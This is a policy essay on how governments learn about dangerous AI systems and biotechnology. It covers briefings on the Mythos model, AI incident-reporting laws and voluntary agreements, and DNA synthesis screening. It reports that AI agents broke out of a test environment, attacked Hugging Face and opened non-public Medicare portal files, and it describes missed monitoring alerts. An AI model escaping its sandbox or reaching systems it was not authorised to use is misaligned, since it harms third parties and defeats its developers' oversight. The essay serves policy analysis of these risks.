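Anthropic told the US government about Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it, but the public first learned of the model by accident. A configuration error exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including drafts about the model, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*.

Before the limited release on 7 April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on how the model could help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. The briefings included staff from CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. NDTV Profit's *White House Works To Give US Agencies Access To Anthropic Mythos AI* attributes this to an unnamed company official and does not date the briefings, so officials may have had weeks of warning or only days.

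Access varied widely among other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its findings within a week of the announcement. Of the eight other European national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

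American agencies that knew about Mythos could not necessarily use it. In April the White House budget office told departments that it was preparing safeguards for access, but it did not promise access or give a date. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders still had no clear instructions two months later. CISA got full access to the preview only around 10 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

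Even the developer, OpenAI, was slow to understand what was happening in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. By 26 May, one of its teams had noticed models reaching the internet from a test environment meant to block access, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

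The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

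American authorities therefore first heard of the attack from the victim. An unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said OpenAI has been in contact with the government since it learned of the breach, but the article gives no exact date. The company is unlikely to have identified its own agents as the attackers much before 20 July.

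If OpenAI had reported the 27 June alert, officials would have had two weeks before the attack peaked. But they might not have acted on a warning that OpenAI's own staff did not consider serious enough to stop a test.

Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the evaluations continue. The events of May and June support that charge but do not show that the company knew about the July break-in while it was happening. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which examined the incident at OpenAI's request, looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not determine when the company learned of the unauthorised behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

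Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that researchers told Reuters the activity appeared to go further than the company had described. It also notes that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them.

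The Australian government waited much longer for a warning. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach in a later review of its test and training runs and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from emails and text messages released to parliament.

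Services Australia checked that mailbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September its staff confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, three months after the breach.

| Period in the Medicare case | Dates in 2026 | Days |
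|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From OpenAI's record until its email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first two periods add up to 83 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's figure of 84, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, appears to run from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

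OpenAI said it had needed the time between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of receiving the email, and OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it investigated. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Australian officials rated the incident as low impact. But in June neither the company nor the government appears to have known about the breach, so neither could have been sure then that its effects were limited.

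OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days without telling Australia. An incident-reporting law could have prevented most of that delay, but shortening the 54 days before the company recorded the breach would have required better monitoring.

The three cases give mixed support to the idea that agencies learn late because they no longer fund the work. The link is fairly direct for Mythos, because a DARPA manager who had funded the model would probably have followed its development, whereas officials had to wait for Anthropic to brief them. Such a manager might also have heard of OpenAI's problems in May and June, but could not have learned of a break-in as it happened when OpenAI itself had missed it. Lost funding explains little in the Australian case, because Australia had never funded American AI laboratories. Its officials didn't know about the test because a private company abroad was running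 it on an internal model.

### System cards and purchased models

Agencies may still see more of frontier AI than they saw of some earlier technologies. Bell Laboratories told the armed forces about the transistor a week before it told the public. Anthropic briefed officials before releasing Mythos and then published a detailed account of its tests. Agencies can also use a model themselves, which is a better check on the model's abilities than a contractor's progress report.

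Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that American intelligence agencies, working with Anthropic, used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems, and that it found some within hours. Senator Mark Warner went further, telling a hearing that the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems. The official who spoke to Finley cautioned that finding a weakness within hours does not mean the model could exploit it in that time. Even on this more modest account, the agencies learned of weaknesses in their own networks that they could not have learned of from a system card.

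This objection is strong for released models but weaker for models still in development. An agency that wants to change a model's design needs to know about it before the design is settled. By the time a system card appears, the developer has trained the model and usually decided how to release it. Testing agreements can give some agencies access earlier, but by then a company may already have been using the model for weeks.

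A commercial AI model can also behave very differently from the version used inside the company. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was running them without the safeguards it puts on its products. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but safety filters blocked the work, so the team used an open-weight model on its own computers. A government that tested only the commercial version of a model could underestimate what the developer's staff, or someone who stole the weights, could do with it.

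Developers also decide what to leave out of their public documents. OpenAI published 37 pages on the Hugging Face incident but left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini points out. On 16 September it published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models, none of which covered the Medicare breach it had reported privately six days earlier. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI uses a slower track for cases affecting third parties. There are good reasons to let an organisation fix a weakness before it becomes public, but in the meantime other governments with similar portals could not learn from the case.

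An agency can lose access to a product for reasons unrelated to its need. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, a newer version of the model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some companies kept the older preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Parts of the National Security Agency, the main American signals intelligence agency, also lost Mythos 5 that month during the dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

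## How governments can be told about dangerous AI systems

An agency that relies on a company's goodwill, or on White House approval, can suddenly lose access to a model, as ENISA and parts of the NSA did in June 2026. Legally requiring AI developers to report to the agency would give it a firmer claim to information, but the United States has had no general federal reporting requirement for them since January 2025. Federal agencies rely mainly on voluntary agreements, while California and the European Union require some reports.

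| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | What | When | Penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duty of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of very large models, to the Commerce Department | Training plans, security, test results | Ongoing; every three months under a draft rule | Fine or prison | Incidents between reports |
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Five developers, to CAISI | Models for testing | Before and after release | None | Accidents inside the company |
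| Order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | Willing developers, to the NSA and other agencies | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | None | Biological risks; models with no planned release |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies, to their own boards and auditors | Compliance with internal controls | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | None | No announced report to government |
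| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Most incidents that injure nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers, to a state office | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Anything before 2027 |
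| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of the largest general models, to the European Commission | New large models; serious incidents | Two weeks for a new model; "without undue delay" for an incident | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Research models never offered in Europe |
| Senate contractor bill (proposed) | Companies with large Pentagon AI deals, to the Pentagon | Thefts, vulnerabilities, worrying model behaviour | 72 hours or seven days | Not yet law | Companies without such deals |

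### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden created the federal reporting duty in an executive order of 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act. The order applied to any company that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which need much less computing power.

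Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what training they had under way or planned, how they protected the model, who held its weights, and how it had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Companies with very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and computing power. Officials could therefore learn about a model before its training began, earlier than most current channels allow. The reports resembled those a DARPA contractor sends to a programme manager, but the government was not paying for the work and could not use the order to change or stop it.

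In September 2024 the department proposed that developers report every three months, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Trump did not need Congress to remove the reporting duty because Biden had imposed it by executive order. Some critics had also doubted that a defence production law could support permanent supervision of a commercial industry, and no court ruled on the question before the repeal.

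### Testing agreements in Washington and London

The Commerce Department kept its AI testing centre after the repeal. It had set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The centre's new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

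OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so CAISI could measure a model's full abilities.

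The agreements also allow tests in classified settings with specialists from other agencies, who can make judgments that few private testers could. A nuclear weapons expert, for example, can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous without having to tell the company which detail matters.

But no law requires a developer to sign an agreement or to bring CAISI every model. The agreements also mainly cover tests of models, so CAISI could find that a model is good at hacking without learning that it had already broken out of the developer's own test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is also still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way.

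CAISI is also very small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by the Associated Press in November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, less than half of DARPA's 2013 award to Moderna. The centre's director lost his job within days in April, his replacement left after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

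The administration has brought the centre closer to the White House and renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two unnamed former officials then told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

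Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters think that working near the president could bring the centre more money and attention. A direct route to the White House could also speed up an urgent warning, and the Associated Press gives no example of an altered result. But the centre has already stopped publishing its results, so foreign governments, state officials and most companies cannot see them, though federal officials still may.

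Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, but it too needs developers' consent because it has no legal power to demand a model. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. The US government has since reportedly asked to test new models first. That would leave Britain less time to prepare before a release, and Britain could not use the law to insist on equal treatment. The British institute may now be the more useful source of warnings for other countries because it published its findings on Mythos.

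### The June 2026 order and the White House accord

Trump added another voluntary channel on 2 June 2026, this time run largely by security agencies. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals only with the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It told agencies to develop classified tests within 60 days and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials.

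Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners might include a bank or a power company that wants to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals do.

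The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could follow the order and give officials only a few days. Officials may have longer than that before the public can use the model, because trusted partners get it first. But if a developer intends to keep a model for its own staff, there is no partner release to set a date by which officials should have access. The order also leaves out biological weapons and loss of control over a model, except where the danger comes from the model's ability to hack.

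The order states its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of models. Congress could still require either.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the tests or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

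Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy about the rest is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no public criteria determine who can be a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the tests, because these centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision.

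On 29 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, Trump and six companies signed a White House accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. The accord extended to Meta and Nvidia, which had not been among CAISI's five partners in May, but it calls for companies to monitor themselves.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards, and an independent board committee is to meet to review its compliance.

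These steps could help a company notice a problem sooner, which would have mattered in the Medicare case. But the published milestones do not include telling the government. An auditor who finds a serious weakness would report it to the company paying for the audit. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

### Reporting laws in the states and the European Union

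California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices and lets government bodies check their claims. Its purpose is to gather evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use.

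Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is one of the few American requirements that cover unreleased models. But the office receives only the company's own account of the risk and has no access to the model.

The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but it does not have to. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries.

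The law's biggest limitation as an alert channel is its narrow definition of an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. Deception by a model to evade its developer's controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

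The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarizes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve certain kinds of conduct. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

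California's lawmakers narrowed the reporting requirement in their AI safety law before passing it. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the law requires reports of hacking only in cases of physical harm, while New York's bill also covered potential harm.

Enforcement is another weakness of California's SB 53. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for a company such as Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

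New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor negotiated changes that brought the 2025 bill closer to California's law, so the earlier comparison may overstate how much more developers will report to New York than to California.

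In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first law in the country to require outside safety audits of AI developers, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Before anything goes wrong, auditors might discover that a company monitors its tests badly, but they are unlikely to be present when an agent escapes.

EU law imposes duties earlier in a model's life. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a general-purpose model will use more than 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets firmer deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

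These EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million, much harder to ignore than California's maximum. However, the duties apply to models that developers offer in Europe, so an experimental model that never leaves an American laboratory may fall outside them. The Commission also has no general obligation to share what it learns with the US government.

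The main proposal for a new federal duty is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Companies training the most capable models would have to report safety incidents and undergo independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The act would give federal agencies both a way to receive alerts and the power to act on them, which they now lack.

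The bill could also reduce the number of alerts. The original version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a weak federal duty could have replaced a stronger state one. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict, and to expand incident reporting. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

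### Whistleblowers, subpoenas and Pentagon contracts

An employee can warn a government about something the company has chosen not to report. Under California's SB 53, employees may take their concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The law also requires large developers to keep a channel for internal warnings and bars them from punishing staff for protected reports. Employees can sue if a company retaliates and recover their legal fees if they win, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

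This protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another team who notices something odd might not qualify. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and its AI Office accepts anonymous tips. Both systems depend on someone recognising the danger and being willing to risk a well-paid career to report it.

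Congress can compel testimony and documents, but it usually does so after an incident becomes public. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January 2027 they will chair the committees that issue subpoenas, and they have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their agenda. A subpoena could reveal warnings that a company ignored months earlier. The possibility of having to explain a delay under oath could also make executives more careful about reporting the next incident.

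A group of House members has also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to respond quickly to incidents through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. Asking these contacts may be faster than issuing a subpoena, but a caucus cannot compel a company to answer.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Senate contractor bill in October 2026, which would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to require reports. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

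These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights and any past "unprompted autonomous actions", and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

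The bill would cover much that SB 53 leaves out, because companies would have to report a model's behaviour even if it had injured no one. But the reporting duty would again depend on sales. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight technology companies and left out Anthropic because of their dispute. A department that excludes a developer from its contracts may also lose the right to be told about that developer's accidents.

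### Which channels would have caught the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026, is a good test case because its timeline is fairly well known.

California's law was in force throughout, but it did not require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control, both of which the law lists as catastrophic conduct. But nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

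None of the voluntary channels guaranteed an alert either. OpenAI was free to call CAISI at any time, but their agreement covered model testing and did not oblige OpenAI to report a failed experiment. Officials finalised the June order's framework only after the attack, and the accord came later. The EU's rules probably did not help, since at least one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

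If OpenAI had instead been under a reporting duty that clearly covered such an event, the date of the alert would have depended on the deadline and on what counted as discovering the event.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | 72-hour deadline | Seven-day deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team notices models reaching the internet | 26 May | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| A security tool flags suspicious activity | 27 June | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
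| OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible | 20 July | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August |

Even a 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have expired after OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. California's 15-day deadline would have produced an alert a month before the attack peaked if it had been counted from 26 May. In this case, a law that covered early warning signs would have helped much more than one with a shorter deadline.

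An early report might still have made little difference. In May no one at OpenAI seems to have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face, so officials could not have known to warn Hugging Face. California's emergency office also has no authority to stop a test. An agency with technical staff might have helped most by asking how the models had reached the internet and whether OpenAI had closed the gap.

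An OpenAI employee could have contacted the authorities in May or June without waiting for a deadline, but could hardly have been confident that SB 53's whistleblower protection covered the weaker signs that came before the attack. The state later decided that even the attack itself was too minor for the law's reporting duty.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July. Senator Hawley opened his investigation in September, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He relied on laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case may produce useful evidence, but it came too late to warn anyone in July.

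A short deadline would have mattered more in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The American laws alone would not have ensured this, because the reports they require go to American officials.

### Voluntary access and legal duties

The best recent evidence for voluntary reporting involves the cryptography that protects internet traffic. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. After assessing the discoveries with the companies, the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They expected criminals and foreign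 adversaries to gain similar capabilities eventually and urged industry to upgrade its systems faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement, published by OpenAI, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models that no outside customer could use, and had "promptly" told the government. DARPA might once have received this sort of alert from its own contractors. Anthropic made its report even though the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had designated it a supply-chain risk. The companies have not published exact dates for their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

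Supporters of voluntary access can point out that it lets agencies start testing without waiting for Congress and revise an agreement when the technology changes. Companies may also speak more openly to scientists trying to understand a model than to an enforcement office that can fine them. They may even hand over versions of a model without safeguards, which they would want to keep from an agency they did not trust.

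Some of these advantages do not require a voluntary system. Congress could order classified testing and protect trade secrets, just as California already keeps its incident reports confidential. The strongest argument for a voluntary system is candour, because a company that expects a lawsuit may tell its staff to write as little as possible. But OpenAI could have reported its failures in May and June without facing any new penalty, and there is no sign that it did.

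The companies' incentives probably explain the difference between the two cases. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is to blame for a weakness in widely used cryptography, and the companies need the government's help to fix it because their own systems are exposed too. Reporting that agents have escaped from a badly secured test, however, invites investigations and may delay a product. Voluntary channels are therefore least dependable for incidents that would embarrass a company.

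A legal duty to disclose applies to reluctant companies as well as willing ones, and gives their lawyers a reason to recommend disclosure. It also gives careful companies some protection from competitors that stay silent. Developers now accept part of this argument. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, it backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside audits, but not the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

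Opponents of broader duties worry that rules will be based on guesses. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation by requiring disclosure and incident reports instead of fixed technical requirements or advance approval. This is a good argument against telling companies how to build models while the science is unsettled, but a weaker one for defining incidents narrowly. Lawmakers wanted SB 53 to supply evidence about AI risks, yet it did not require a report on the best-known AI accident of the year.

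Under a broader duty, an office with a few technical specialists could handle several times the 80 known incidents that Bonta counted at OpenAI, which include the attack on Hugging Face. To avoid overwhelming a small office with trivial reports, lawmakers could limit the duty to cases in which a model gains access it was not supposed to have or evades its developer's controls. They could also allow a brief provisional notice while the company investigates. Such a law would have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May.

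## How governments can be told about dangerous biotechnology

Governments can learn about dangerous biotechnology from DNA suppliers, a source of warning they lack for software. A scientist can design a gene privately on a computer, but most laboratories then order the DNA from a commercial supplier, which sees the sequence and the customer's name. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks both for signs of danger. The supplier may then notice that someone is trying to obtain dangerous material, but suppliers have largely been free to decide whether to tell a government.

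### How a supplier checks an order

When someone orders synthetic DNA, the supplier confirms who they are and uses software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist checks whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share some DNA with harmful ones. The supplier may then ask what the material is for and whether the customer works somewhere with a good reason to use it. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds broad agreement on this approach among an international standard, British and American rules, and the industry's own protocol. All call for identity checks on every customer and closer checks on orders that contain a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help someone make a dangerous biological agent.

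| Step | Who decides | Does a government agency hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives and the supplier checks the customer's identity | The supplier | No |
| Software checks the sequence | The supplier, or a screening company it hires | Usually not, though new US rules will require reports of flagged orders |
| A specialist reviews a doubtful order | The supplier | Usually not |
| The supplier fills the order | The supplier | Only if the shipment needs a licence or official approval |
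| The supplier refuses the order | The supplier | Only if someone also reports it |
| The supplier reports the order | The supplier | Yes, in the United States usually the FBI |

According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, suppliers are expected to find and refuse suspicious orders, while governments investigate whether a dangerous person is behind them. In most countries, the main legal penalties come from export controls, which apply only if a supplier ships dangerous material abroad without the right licence.

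Even for domestic orders, and whoever funds the customer, American suppliers may not send certain regulated sequences, such as those for some toxins on the select agent list, to people without authorisation. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out that suppliers therefore have to do at least some screening to comply with the law. But the ban does not itself require them to tell the government when someone places such an order.

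Companies have found reporting harder than screening. In 2006 seven DNA suppliers formed a consortium and worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Epstein and colleagues explain that suppliers want customers to trust them with valuable intellectual property, which makes it difficult to report a customer to the police. But if a supplier refuses an order without reporting it, the FBI does not learn that someone may have tried to obtain dangerous DNA.

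### American rules based on federal funding

The US health department published the world's first national screening guidance in 2010, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The guidance was voluntary and covered double-stranded DNA. In 2023 the department extended it to RNA and single-stranded DNA, and to makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers.

The Biden administration then tied screening to research money. Under the White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), laboratories with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed it. The first stage, planned for April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The second, planned for October 2026, was to lower the minimum to 50. It would also add sequences that contribute to disease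 or toxicity even if they come from no listed organism, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. On 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned suppliers that the second stage would begin in 11 days and that the promised guidance for it had still not appeared.

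The White House issued the replacement policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November. Federally funded laboratories will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers with simulated attacks. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

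The new policy should make warnings more likely to reach the government. The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders, but a supplier may hesitate for fear of offending a customer. Screeners will now also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

The FBI could also receive too many reports. If screeners flagged 10,000 orders in a year and only ten deserved an investigation, the FBI would have to handle 999 reports naming innocent scientists for every useful one. Much will depend on the reporting procedures, which NIST has yet to write. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

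A federally funded laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Laboratories without federal funding, which do an estimated 25 per cent of the research on human pathogens in the United States, can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves both groups may choose to screen every order, but NTI says that nothing requires it to do so for private customers.

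Biosecurity specialists cautiously welcomed the policy. In Wang Fang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to make DNA harder to misuse, but says some important terms are still vague and biosafety officers will have much more work. He hopes companies will extend screening to all their customers.

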